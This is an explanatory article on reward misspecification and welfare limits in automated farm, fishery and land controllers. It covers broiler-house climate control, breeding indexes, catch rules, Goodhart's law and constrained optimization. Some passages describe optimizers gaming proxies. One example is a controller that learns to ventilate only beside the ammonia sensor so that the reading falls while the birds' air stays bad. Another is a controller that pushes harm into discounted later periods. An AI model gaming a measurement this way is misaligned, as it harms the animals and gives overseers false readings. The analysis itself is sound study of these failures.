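# Automated control of farms, fisheries and land: reward misspecification and welfare constraints

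## Automated control of animals and ecosystems: the basic ideas

Automated control in farming, fishing and land management means using a rule or program to make a repeated decision about living things. The decision may be how warm to keep a barn, where a herd may graze today, which bulls father the next generation of calves, or how many tonnes of cod a fleet may land. Some of the rules are decades old and fit on one page, while others are neural networks trained in simulation. Each is designed around a quantity or target that someone specified, but the animals and habitats it affects can fare well or badly in ways that the quantity or target does not measure.

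### A chicken house run by computer

A typical American broiler house, a shed for chickens raised for meat, is 40 to 50 feet wide and 400 to 600 feet long. According to *Basic Introduction to Broiler Housing Environmental Control*, a University of Georgia guide for farmers, almost all modern houses rely on an electronic controller, which can keep the air temperature within five degrees Fahrenheit of a target whatever the weather. A conventional thermostat is a single switch triggered by temperature, whereas an electronic controller, according to the University of Kentucky, links one or more sensors to relays that start and stop equipment. In a broiler house, that equipment includes heaters, fans, air inlets, evaporative cooling and lights.

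The target temperature falls as the chicks grow. They cannot fully maintain their own body temperature until they are about 14 days old, so the floor starts at 85 to 90 °F, and the controller then lowers the house temperature by perhaps half a degree to a degree a day. In cold weather, the fans run on a timer, just long enough to remove moisture and ammonia from droppings. As the house warms, the controller switches from the timer to temperature readings and turns on more fans. In hot weather, fans at one end pull air down the whole length of the building at 500 feet per minute, and the wind chill cools the birds. The grower enters the settings for all of this. Mississippi State University Extension, in *Spring and Fall Broiler Production Presents Challenges*, warns that if those settings are 5 °F too cool, the flock will be raised at 5 °F below the right temperature.

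Take away the equipment and what remains is a loop. The controller takes an observation (the temperature readings) and chooses an action (fans on, heaters off); the action changes the house, and the changed house yields the next observation. A *controller*, in this broad sense, is any rule or program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses an action on it. Researchers usually add a *reward*, a number that scores each step. Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, a framework for training programs to manage simulated crops, write this in the standard way. At step t the program receives an observation and takes an action, the simulator returns a reward r_t, and training tries to make the total as large as possible:

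R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The number γ sets how much later rewards count. The total R is the *objective*, and the rule that leads from observations to actions is the *policy*. Gui and colleagues describe every task by what the program observes, what it can do and what it is rewarded for. An animal's interests can be left out of any of the three. If a house has no ammonia sensor, the program can't observe ammonia. A program that controls only fans and heaters can't reduce crowding, even if it measures crowding accurately.

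An ordinary broiler-house controller adjusts conditions to bring a sensor reading to a target, and it computes no reward. But people choose the target to serve an objective, roughly the weight that birds gain for each unit of feed and fuel. UGA Extension values comfort for this reason, since a comfortable bird does not divert energy from growth to keeping warm or cool. Air temperature then serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. It is an imperfect proxy because humidity, air speed and ammonia also affect the birds, yet most such systems rely on air temperature alone, according to *A Heuristic and Data Mining Model for Predicting Broiler House Environment Suitability*. A sensor too close to a heater also leaves large areas of the house too cool, according to Mississippi State University Extension's *Managing Heat and Minimum Ventilation Systems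 in the Broiler House*. Engineers can add sensors for other conditions. *A smart automatic control and monitoring system for environmental control* describes a poultry-house unit that also measures ammonia and methane and starts the fans when either gas builds up.

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between the written objective and what its designers or the affected parties want, which optimization then exploits. A 5 °F entry error also creates a gap, but optimization doesn't exploit it. Ventilation in cold weather expels heated air, so a controller scored only on growth and fuel would do better by running the fans less, until bad air slowed growth. Ammonia would rise in the meantime. Mississippi State University Extension considers a general ammonia setting impossible because litter, diet and season make every house different, so it leaves the matter to the grower's last check at night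 and first check in the morning. Growers face the same pressure to save fuel, and in the winter of 2013–14, when propane was scarce and expensive, some in Mississippi and elsewhere kept their birds cooler than normal.

A *welfare constraint* limits what a controller may do to animals, or the state it may leave them in. The European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) sets several for broiler chickens. In houses with more than 33 kilograms of live bird per square metre, ammonia may not exceed 20 parts per million at the height of the birds' heads, and when it is hotter than 30 °C outside, the house may be at most 3 °C hotter than the outside air. On a mild afternoon with plenty of airflow, the ammonia limit doesn't affect what the controller does. On a freezing night, a fuel-saving controller might cut ventilation until ammonia reached 20 parts per million and hold it there. The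 limit is then a *binding constraint*, meaning that the best permitted policy keeps ammonia exactly at the limit, and moving the limit to 15 or 25 would change how the fans run. Designers can instead subtract from the reward the harm done multiplied by a number λ, called the *penalty weight*. If λ is small relative to the price of propane, the best-scoring policy still saves gas and lets the ammonia rise.

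### Five kinds of controller

Controllers differ in how much their designers decide in advance. The chicken house has a *set-point controller*, the type that leaves the least undecided. People fix both the target and the response, and a mistake in the settings stays about as large as they made it.

A *selection index* is a weighted sum of an animal's traits that breeders use to choose parents. They score each candidate as I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x is the animal's estimated merit for a trait such as growth or milk yield and each b is the weight on that trait. Each cycle of scoring and selection takes a generation. The formula does not specify which biological changes will raise the next generation's scores, and a trait with no weight can change along with the weighted traits.

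A *harvest control rule* is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit. Suppose a rule allows a catch of 20% of any stock of at least 100,000 tonnes and lowers that percentage proportionally for smaller stocks. If the estimate is 80,000 tonnes, the rule allows a catch of 16%, or 12,800 tonnes. The arithmetic leaves no room for bargaining or error, so both shift to the stock estimate and the choice of the 20% and 100,000-tonne figures.

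In *reinforcement learning* (RL), designers supply a reward instead of writing the response themselves, and the program finds a policy by trial and error that collects as much of that reward as possible. The program can operate the equipment directly or choose set points for an ordinary inner controller; *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (2023) describes both arrangements for heating and cooling in buildings. A small mistake in the reward can have a large effect, because training favours whatever scores well, including a policy that exploits a gap nobody noticed. Theorists have worked out conditions under which this pushes interests omitted from the reward toward their worst values. Even a reward without such a gap can lead to unwanted behaviour. The default reward in AgriManager is the value of the harvest minus the cost of inputs, and in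 some of Gui and colleagues' runs training stalled near a policy of doing nothing, since inaction has no input costs.

A *language-model agent* is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools or controls that let it act toward a goal. Such an agent also has to interpret its goal. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors across a simulated pasture. The models are told that they will be scored on crops delivered and teamwork, and in one version also on "morality", which is left undefined. Neither version lists the treatment of animals as part of the score. When a pig blocks the route, the model has to decide whether a detour is worth the fuel.

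Designers can restrict some of that freedom. In the irrigation system described in *Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the day's watering, a soil-water model simulates the effects, and a fixed formula caps the amount at what the soil can still hold after the expected rain. The language model cannot change the cap. On field records from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, the system used about 51% less water than a replay of the historical schedule. This result is retrospective, so it depends on a model of how the soil would have responded to a watering schedule that was never applied.

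These kinds overlap (Gui and colleagues train a language model by RL), but most automated control in 2026 uses the older ones. Set-point controllers run in almost every modern American broiler house, breeders of cattle, pigs and poultry routinely use indexes to select animals, and harvest control rules guide catch limits in many large commercial fisheries. RL controllers and language-model agents for farms exist mainly in simulators, on recorded data or in trials. The language models in *SlowLab* (2026) run experiments in simulated greenhouses of 96 square metres. *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy* (2026) presents a cattle-barn controller, also in simulation, that predicts the effects of its actions before choosing one. Other systems give advice and leave the farmer to act, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for Agentic On-Farm Decision Support Systems*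 (2025) examines this use.

The same gap exists in *precision livestock farming* (PLF), the use of sensors and algorithms to monitor or manage farm animals continuously. Guo, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Navigating AI deployment in precision livestock farming* that most research has gone into developing new algorithms and testing them in controlled settings, and much less into making them work on commercial farms.

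How rigid a controller is is separate from how far it acts alone. The chicken-house computer is about as rigid as a controller can be, and it runs all night with nobody present. A harvest control rule is just as rigid, but its output goes to officials. In *Agentic artificial intelligence for pasture-based dairy systems*, Eastwood and colleagues (2026) grade autonomy from 0, a spreadsheet, to 5, a program that runs the entire farm. A gate that sorts cows by fixed rules already counts as level 1. Their examples are potential uses and become more speculative at higher levels. They call it vital that animal welfare stay a priority in highly autonomous systems, yet the objective they name for the level 5 farm is long-term profitability and sustainability.

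### When the controlled system is alive

A chicken neither uses nor operates the controller that manages its house. It cannot report a fault, refuse a decision or leave, whereas a cold office worker can complain, put on a sweater or override the thermostat. Auburn University describes producers who lose every bird in a house because a thunderstorm trips the main breaker and nobody has connected the curtain drops, a backup that opens the side walls to outside air. Brazilek and colleagues call the animals in their game "a moral patient that never speaks". A moral patient is a being whose interests count whether or not it can speak up for them.

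Animals' behavior can show that they are too cold or too hot. Cold chicks crowd together and hot birds pant. A person can see this behavior, but a temperature sensor cannot detect it. Mississippi State University Extension advises growers to sit in the poultry house at different hours of the day and night and watch the birds.

Animals also differ from one another, and an average hides this. If five sensors read 76 °F and one reads 66 °F, the average is just over 74 °F, which may be on target even while the birds at one end huddle. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* reports that uneven heating leaves some birds in cold areas, which may weaken their immunity and slow their growth. Monitoring each animal would help. Constance Li explains in *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* that a cow or a pig is worth enough to justify this, but chickens and fish are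 cheap, usually cannot carry sensors and are hard for cameras to tell apart in a crowd. Chickens and fish are also the great majority of farmed animals.

*Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (Ryan and Blok, 2026) defines stakeholders as those who may benefit from or be harmed by the actions under discussion, a definition that includes animals. Here the word covers the people concerned and any animal, population or ecosystem whose condition a controller changes. These stakeholders are of two quite different kinds. A *sentient* stakeholder has experiences, so its life feels some way to it. An *ecological* stakeholder, such as a cod stock or a wetland, has a size and a state of health but no feelings of its own.

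A fish is both an individual animal and a member of a population. A good catch limit can keep the population abundant for a century without changing how each fish dies. The interests of individuals and populations can also conflict, as when rangers kill introduced predators to save a native bird species. A limit that protects one therefore may not protect the other.

### Welfare and productivity

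Animal scientists have defined an animal's welfare by its feelings, by its health and bodily functioning, and by its freedom to behave as its species normally does. These definitions often lead to the same assessment, since illness usually feels bad, but not always. A hen in a bare cage, for example, may be free of disease and still have nowhere to nest.

David Mellor and Cam Reid proposed the Five Domains model of animal welfare in 1994. Four of the domains are nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and all of them affect the fifth, the animal's mental state. A broiler-house controller that measures only temperature covers part of one domain, the physical environment. The European directive covers more. It requires dry litter for the birds, at least six hours of darkness in every 24 for most of the flock's life, and two inspections a day. But it regulates conditions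 that people can check, so the birds' mental state still has to be inferred.

The philosopher Bernard Rollin argued that productivity was once a fair proxy for animal welfare. A cow that was sick, cold or hungry gave less milk, so a farmer who cared only about milk still had to look after the cow. Rollin held that industrial technology broke this link. He called antibiotics and mechanical ventilation "technological sanders" because they let farmers force square pegs into round holes. With them, animals can survive and produce in places that would once have killed them.

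The break between productivity and welfare is real but partial. *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System* reports that maximum productivity needs a temperature range narrower than the chickens' comfort zone, so a controller built for growth should also keep its birds at a comfortable temperature. But European welfare law also lets farms with good climate control crowd their birds more, which is very nearly Rollin's mechanism. As Poultry World reported in *Broiler chickens benefit from new EU welfare rules* (2007), the cap rises from 33 kilograms per square metre to 39 for houses that meet stricter standards, such as ventilation that keeps gases, heat and humidity within set limits. For birds of 2.5 kilograms, that means 15.6 per square metre instead of 13.2.

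Breeding has made broiler chickens grow much faster. Fifty years before UGA Extension wrote its guide, a four-pound broiler took over 12 weeks to raise; a five-pound bird now takes six or seven. The preamble to the European Union's directive cites a scientific committee that concluded in 2000 that this fast growth does not come with a satisfactory level of welfare and health. Adjusting a ventilation controller cannot correct for the effects of breeding.

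| System | Quantity optimized | Who is affected | What the objective leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler-house climate | Growth per unit of feed and fuel, by way of a target temperature | Chickens; people who work in the house | Ammonia where no sensor measures it; the coldest birds; room to move |
| Broiler breeding | Weighted sum of traits, with growth and feed efficiency prominent | Every later generation of birds | Any aspect of health or behaviour that has no weight |
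| Fishery catch limit | Catch over the long run, with a safe stock size | The stock, its predators, fishing crews | How individual fish die; species that the rule does not cover |
| Simulated crop management (Gui and colleagues, default reward) | Value of the harvest minus cost of inputs | In a real field: farmers, soil life, rivers downstream | Fertilizer runoff; wildlife in the field |
| Simulated tractor crew (Brazilek and colleagues, version without "morality") | Crops delivered, and teamwork | Farm and wild animals in the pasture | The animals' lives |

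## Theory: what happens to interests the objective leaves out

A farm has limited floor space, fuel and labour, so using more for one purpose leaves less for others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this kind of scarcity mathematically and asked what a capable optimizer does to the things its objective omits. Under their assumptions, if the optimizer settles on a final state, each omitted thing is at its minimum in that state.

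### The omission theorem

The model describes the world by L attributes that a person values. For a chicken house, these might be growth, clean air, space and health care. True value U rises whenever any attribute rises. A cost function C limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives the optimizer a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the optimizer changes the world by any means until the proxy is as high as the limit on C allows.

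We can prove by contradiction that the omitted attributes end at their minimum. Suppose the process has settled while air quality, which the proxy ignores, is still slightly above its lowest level. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering air quality a little frees some of the budget for a little more growth. The new state is within the budget and scores higher on the proxy, so the process had not settled. The proof does not assume any ill will toward the birds, and it holds however small the gain in growth is.

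Suppose a farm has 10 units of resource to split among growth and three welfare attributes. The true value of a split is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit given to an attribute adds less than the one before. An equal split gives the best possible result, 4 × √2.5, or about 6.32. An optimizer scored only on growth puts all 10 units there and gets √10, or about 3.16. If two of the welfare attributes are added to the proxy, the optimizer gives 3.33 units each to growth and those two attributes. This raises the true value to about 5.48, but the third welfare attribute still gets nothing.

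The damage can come after an initial improvement. Suppose the farm starts with 1 unit on each attribute and 6 units idle, for a true value of 4. If the optimizer uses the idle units first, growth rises to 7 and the true value to about 5.65. The optimizer then starts taking units from the welfare attributes, and the true value falls to 3.16. Anyone who judged the system only on its first few months would have approved of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their own example, a website that ranks posts for its users. Whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy, the true value rose at first and ended below its starting point.

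In the farm example, the loss stops at 3.16 because no attribute can go below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Roughly, these are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable, and that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. A legal limit, such as the European cap on ammonia, effectively raises that minimum, and the first proof implies that the legal limit will be binding.

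How much of this carries over to a real barn depends on two assumptions. One is that optimization runs to completion. A thermostat searches for nothing, and a grower with settled habits may stop far short of the extreme, so the theorem bears more on learned controllers and on decades of competition between farms. The other is that every attribute competes with every other for resources, which is what people deny when they say that healthy animals are productive animals. (In the model, holding the omitted attributes fixed, or revising the proxy as conditions change, can prevent the loss.)

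### Goodhart's law

An objective that includes an interest can still harm it by measuring it badly. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the measurement. A bull's measured merit is his true merit plus luck, such as a good season for the daughters whose milk the breeder recorded. If merit and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a bull who scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points above average in true merit, though choosing him still helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. But according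 to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the effect depends on the shape of the noise. Bell-curve errors produce only a weak effect, whereas errors with a thick enough tail of extreme values can reverse the relationship, so that among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. A fishery survey could have errors like that if a net occasionally passes through a dense shoal.

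*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization moves a system out of the range in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. In an ordinary herd, a cow that gives plenty of milk is probably healthy. Breeders who select for yield over many generations end up with cows unlike any in the original herd, and high yield may then go with lameness and poor fertility.

In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the measurement without affecting the goal, or breaks the link between them. Suppose a controller can open air inlets one at a time and its reward depends on a single ammonia sensor. Opening the inlet beside the sensor lowers the reading while ammonia stays high at the far end of the house. Training favours any action that lowers the reading, so the controller can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

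The *adversarial* kind involves someone else with their own goals. Suppose a chicken buyer who wants fewer birds to suffer pays a bonus for low recorded mortality and counts culled birds as deaths. A grower can earn the bonus by leaving crippled birds alive until slaughter day, which makes those birds suffer longer.

### Clark's extinction result

In all of these cases, something is missing from the objective or poorly measured, but harm can occur without either fault. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that an owner who wants only profit, and calculates it correctly, may do best by fishing a stock to extinction. Fisheries economists had previously held that a private owner, unlike competing crews, would never fish a stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, whatever the interest rate.

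Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the reasoning. A stock of size x grows each year by

F(x) = r x (1 − x/K)

where r is its growth rate when small and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock stops growing. Assume a constant price and a negligible cost of catching fish. The owner can land one more tonne today and invest the money at the discount rate d, the yearly return available elsewhere. Or the owner can leave that tonne in the sea, which changes all later yearly growth by F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K) tonnes. The best stock is the one at which the two returns are equal:

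x* = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

With d = 0.08, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.93 for a program that collects a reward once a year, a fast-growing stock with r = 0.5 should stay at 0.42K. That is a little under the K/2 that gives the largest sustainable catch, and it still yields 97% of that catch. For a slow-growing stock with r = 0.05, the formula gives −0.3K. A stock can't be negative, so the owner's best plan is to sell all of it.

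Suppose, for example, that K is 100,000 tonnes and the slow stock starts at K. The owner could land half at once and keep the other half, which would yield 1,250 tonnes a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, that yield is worth 15,625 tonnes today, so the whole plan is worth 65,625 tonnes. Landing the entire stock at once is worth 100,000. With the fast stock, the owner can land 58,000 tonnes at once and then 12,180 a year, a plan worth about 210,000 tonnes, more than twice the value of landing everything.

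This objective counts the fish only as a source of future income, so it gives no reason to keep them when another source pays better. Other people may value the stock's existence, and Munro and Sumaila note that a term for this value can restrain a public manager, but a private owner has little reason to include one.

The assumption of negligible costs matters because fish usually become harder to find as they become scarce. The last ones may cost more to catch than they sell for, in which case maximizing profit leaves them in the water. If even the last fish can be caught at a profit, Clark's stricter condition for extinction is that d exceeds 2r. The slow stock above doesn't meet that condition at a discount rate of 8%, since 2r is 10%, so its liquidation depends on negligible costs. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* rebuilds Clark's blue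 whale example with a maximum reproductive rate of about 10% a year, which puts the threshold at a discount rate of about 20%.

Economists still argue about how often such conditions hold. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues presented evidence in *Science* that the most profitable stock in real fisheries is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied that this depends on how the catch responds to fishing effort and stock size. In the model, catch is proportional to effort to the power α times stock to the power β. If α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never profitable at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it profitable. Grafton and colleagues' estimates of α and β for one disputed fishery summed to exactly 1. Tightly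 schooling fish have a low β, because boats can find the remaining schools about as easily after the stock shrinks. This account comes from Munro and Sumaila, and Munro was Clark's co-author.

Small changes to the model can change whether extinction is optimal. Sinn (1982) altered one assumption in a related model and found that even a species with very low growth potential should survive. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, gave the stock a minimum viable size, below which it cannot recover, and found that extinction is then optimal at any discount rate if the stock starts small enough. Two owners of the same species may therefore decide differently if one starts with a depleted stock and the other with a healthy one. The growth rate, r, can also change. In *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023), slow-growing species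 disappear first and habitat loss lowers growth rates, so a stock that was once worth keeping can stop being so.

### The productivity objection

Farmers often reply to arguments like these that they can't make money from animals in poor condition, so an objective that counts only profit protects animals anyway. Rollin thought industrial technology had broken this link between profit and the animals' condition.

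Dawkins (2016), in *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, provides good evidence for part of this by collecting cases in which better welfare pays for itself. Dead lambs and piglets earn nothing, and an outbreak of tail-biting is ruinous for both the pigs and the farm. Chickens with burned skin or ulcerated feet sell for less. Straw bedding for dairy cows, which reduces foot disorders, has covered its cost. In these cases the omission theorem's assumption about competing attributes fails, because better bedding gives the farmer more milk to sell as well as a healthier cow.

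McInerney (2002), in *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity*, draws welfare against productivity as a curve. At first both rise together, because shelter, feed and treatment for disease help both the animal and its owner. Welfare then peaks, and each further gain in output reduces it, until the animals can no longer survive the strain and production collapses. A producer who cares only about output has no reason to stop at the peak, and McInerney expects such a producer to go as near to the point of collapse as is prudent, or as the law permits. The curve is conceptual, and he did not fit it to data. NZIER, a New Zealand research institute that uses a similar curve, suggests that many people would put the welfare of caged hens and broilers close to the legal minimum, and that of hill sheep much higher.

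Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, tested the farmers' objection with an example that favours it. They imagined a barn with 50 million square inches of space, in which a hen's welfare and egg production depend on her space in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.99). A hen lays the most eggs, 350 a year, when she has about 150 square inches. By their formulas, her welfare is then 99% of its maximum, so the objection holds so far.

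But the owner earns money per barn. If eggs sell for 10 cents and each hen costs $1, profit is greatest with 1.97 million hens, at about 25 square inches each. Each hen then lays only 108 eggs, and her welfare falls to about 28% of its maximum. The barn produces 213 million eggs instead of 117 million, and profit rises from roughly $11 million to $19 million.

| | Most eggs per hen | Most profit per barn |
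|---|---|---|
| Hens | 333,000 | 1.97 million |
| Space per hen (square inches) | 150 | about 25 |
| Eggs per hen per year | 350 | 108 |
| Welfare, share of maximum | 99% | 28% |

Lusk and Norwood made these numbers up as an illustration, and they accept that the gap on real farms may be smaller, but its direction depends less on the exact numbers. When eggs per hen are at their peak, the curve is flat, so adding one more hen barely reduces the others' laying, while she brings in $35 of eggs against $1 of costs. The owner therefore adds her, and then more hens. The incentive weakens as hens become more expensive. At $10 each, the most profitable space per hen rises to about 80 square inches. It reaches 150 only when a hen costs $35, and at that price the barn makes no profit.

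Real broiler houses show the same conflict. Dawkins, who argues for the objection, accepts that returns rise with stocking density and that denser flocks have more lame, bruised and scratched birds. She adds that the death of a single chicken costs a farm very little, so the farm has less financial reason to protect an individual chicken than a cow. Some of the benefits she lists, such as a lower risk of human disease, go largely to people other than the farmer. A leg disorder that would cripple a broiler at ten weeks costs the grower nothing, because broilers are slaughtered before that age.

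## Theory: ways to write a welfare or ecological limit

Maximizing profit protects animals only up to a point, so anyone who wants more protection has to write it into the controller. The wording matters, because a limit that looks strict can permit a lot of harm. In a chicken house on a cold night, for example, more airflow dilutes the ammonia but also expels warm air. Suppose the night's heating bill in dollars is 1,200 divided by the ammonia level in parts per million (ppm), so that 10 ppm costs $120, 20 ppm costs $60 and 40 ppm costs $30. The figures are made up, but heat loss and dilution do both grow roughly in proportion to airflow.

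### Penalties

Written as a formula, the penalty method is:

score = profit − λ × harm

If harm is measured by the ammonia level a, the controller minimizes propane cost plus a penalty, 1,200/a + λa, and the best level is √(1,200/λ). A penalty weight λ of $3 per ppm gives 20 ppm. A penalty permits any increase in harm that saves more money than it adds in penalty, so the chosen level depends on prices. If propane doubles in price, the same $3 weight gives about 28 ppm, although a given level of ammonia is just as harmful to the birds' lungs as before.

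Choosing λ is hard even when the affected parties can describe their discomfort, which farm animals cannot do. Sanchez and Cai (2025), in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, trained controllers to cool a simulated office in Indiana. With a low weight on discomfort, the controllers often let the rooms leave the comfort range, and with a high weight they raised the electricity bill. Sanchez and Cai point out that discomfort is difficult to price because people differ in how they perceive and tolerate it.

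Some policies also can't be produced by any choice of weight. Suppose a farm has three options for each production cycle. A fast-growing breed earns $10,000 and leaves 1,000 birds lame, a slower breed earns $4,000 and leaves 500 lame, and an empty house earns nothing and leaves none lame. If λ, the penalty per lame bird, is below $10, the fast breed scores highest. Above $10, the empty house does. The slower breed never scores highest, though it may be the compromise most people would choose. Adjusting λ only switches the controller between the two extremes.

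Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object more broadly to combining all objectives into a single score. Engineers usually set the weights, run the program, look at its behaviour and adjust, so they see only a few of the possible compromises. They also have to guess at someone else's preferences, such as the government's in the case of a reservoir. A single score also explains little about why the program chose an action. If the program can report only that another action would have scored 3.451 lower, nobody can tell whether it misjudged the harm or gave it too little weight.

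### Harm budgets

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm out of the score and gives it a budget. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical form of the loop of observation, action and reward, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The problem becomes:

maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
subject to the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … being at most D

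Here c is the harm at each step and D is the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for simulated buildings, where the program minimizes energy use while keeping rooms above a set temperature. Designers choose how much harm to tolerate instead of how heavily to penalize it. This is often easier, since veterinarians can give some guidance on safe ammonia levels, for example.

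The γ in the second line can cause a problem because it gives later harm less weight. With daily steps and a γ of 0.95, harm on day 42 of a flock's life counts only 12% as much as harm on day 1. A controller can then satisfy the budget by postponing harm to the last week, when the birds are heaviest and the house is fullest. A designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1 for harm, or by writing a separate limit for each day.

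To solve such a problem, many algorithms bring back the penalty and adjust its weight automatically. They look for the policy that maximizes

reward − λ × (harm − D)

and they raise λ when harm exceeds the budget and lower it when harm falls below. In the chicken house with a limit of 20 ppm, a starting weight of $1 gives about 35 ppm, so the weight rises. At $5 the level is 15 ppm, so the weight falls, and it settles at $3. If propane doubles, it settles at $6 and the ammonia stays at 20. λ in this role is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

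The weight has to overshoot and undershoot before it settles, and the birds would breathe the resulting air in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues add that a neural network may break limits from the outset because it starts from random settings. This is a good reason to train in a simulator, but the guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy. In Sanchez and Cai's simulations, the constrained controllers cut electricity costs by up to 16.1% and kept violations small, but did not eliminate them.

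### Why controllers stop at the limit

Suppose a controller holds ammonia at 18 ppm when the limit is 20. Letting it rise to 19 would save about $3.50 a night and break no rule, so 18 is not the best permitted level. The same is true of every level below 20, unless the limit isn't binding, as on a mild afternoon. Sanchez and Cai describe an energy-minimizing controller that, for the same reason, keeps rooms as close as possible to the upper temperature limit in summer. Anyone who sets a binding limit should therefore expect the animals to live at it, and should choose a level that would be acceptable every night.

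Once the controller has settled, the Lagrange multiplier λ also equals the extra profit the farm would make if the limit were one unit looser. Economists call this the *shadow price*. At 20 ppm it is $3 per ppm per night, and on the mild afternoon it is zero. A regulator can use it to estimate the cost of a stricter rule, but only for small changes. Tightening the limit from 20 to 15 ppm costs $20 a night, not the $15 estimated from the shadow price, because each further ppm costs more to remove than the last.

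The shadow price measures only what compliance costs the farm, not the value of the birds' welfare. It rises when propane gets more expensive and falls when the house is better insulated. It also measures the grower's financial incentive to cheat. If an ammonia sensor reads 5 ppm too low, the house is at 25 ppm while the display shows 20, and the grower saves $12 a night.

Honest errors have the same effect. If readings scatter evenly around the truth and the controller holds the reading at 20, the true level is above 20 half the time. The remedy is a margin. For bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of σ, the controller should hold the reading at

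limit − 1.64σ

to keep the true level within the limit 95% of the time, or at limit − 2.33σ for 99%. If σ is 2 ppm, these targets are 16.7 and 15.3 ppm, and the heating bill rises by $12 or $18 a night. Averaging four independent sensors would halve σ and with it the margin. Averaging does nothing about an error that all four share, such as drift in the same direction as they age, so σ has to come from tests in working barns.

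A program that searches needs a wider margin than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose a hundred ventilation settings all produce exactly 20 ppm, and the program measures each once. With σ at 2 ppm, the lowest reading will average about 15 ppm. The program will choose that setting because it appears comfortably safe, but the birds will still be exposed to 20 ppm. This is regressional Goodhart again, applied to the constraint. Measuring the chosen setting a second time would reveal the error.

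### Averages, chances and worst cases

A budget for expected harm limits only the average, so an optimizer can allow more harm at some times or in some flocks if it reduces harm in others. Suppose the night's heating bill is still $1,200/a, the milder day's bill is $300/a, and a may average at most 20 ppm over the two equal halves. The cheapest plan is 13.3 ppm by day and 26.7 ppm by night, which costs $67.50, compared with $75 for a steady 20 ppm. Harm can also shift between flocks. In the earlier example, a limit of 500 lame birds per cycle on average lets the farm alternate the fast breed with an empty house. This earns an average of $5,000 a cycle, compared with $4,000 for the slower breed, but every flock raised has 1,000 lame birds.

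A *chance constraint* limits how often harm may exceed a level:

probability that harm > D is at most δ

With δ at 5%, ammonia must stay under 20 ppm in 95% of hours. A 42-day flock lives for 1,008 hours, so the rule permits about 50 hours at or above 20 ppm. Those hours may all come in the same cold snap, and the rule does not limit how high the ammonia goes. The period used to set the limit also matters. A fishery rule might allow a 5% chance each year that a stock falls below its danger level. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such fall in 20 years is 64%, which is very weak protection for a stock that can't recover.

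Designers can limit how severe the worst outcomes are by capping the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. This average is called *conditional value at risk*, and Zhang and colleagues mention several algorithms that use it. It takes more data to estimate than an ordinary average because only one case in twenty counts, and the data may not include the rare disasters that matter most.

A worst-case limit requires harm to stay at or below D in every circumstance on a list. The guarantee doesn't cover circumstances left off the list, such as a thunderstorm that trips the main breaker. But if the list includes a simultaneous failure of the fans, the generator and the alarm, no policy can meet the limit. Somebody has to decide which disasters the farm must be able to survive, and a longer list means paying for more equipment that is mostly idle.

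Averages can also hide differences between animals. A limit on the herd and a limit on each animal look similar:

(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n ≤ H
hᵢ ≤ H for every animal i

If 100 cows share a milking robot and the limit is an average wait of one hour, the herd would comply exactly even if ninety dominant cows waited half an hour each and ten timid ones waited five and a half hours. Norway's limit on salmon lice is also an average per fish. A limit on each animal would protect the timid cows, but it requires measuring every animal. That is rarely practical for chickens, so rules for poultry mostly concern the house or the flock.

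### Ranges, priorities and forbidden actions

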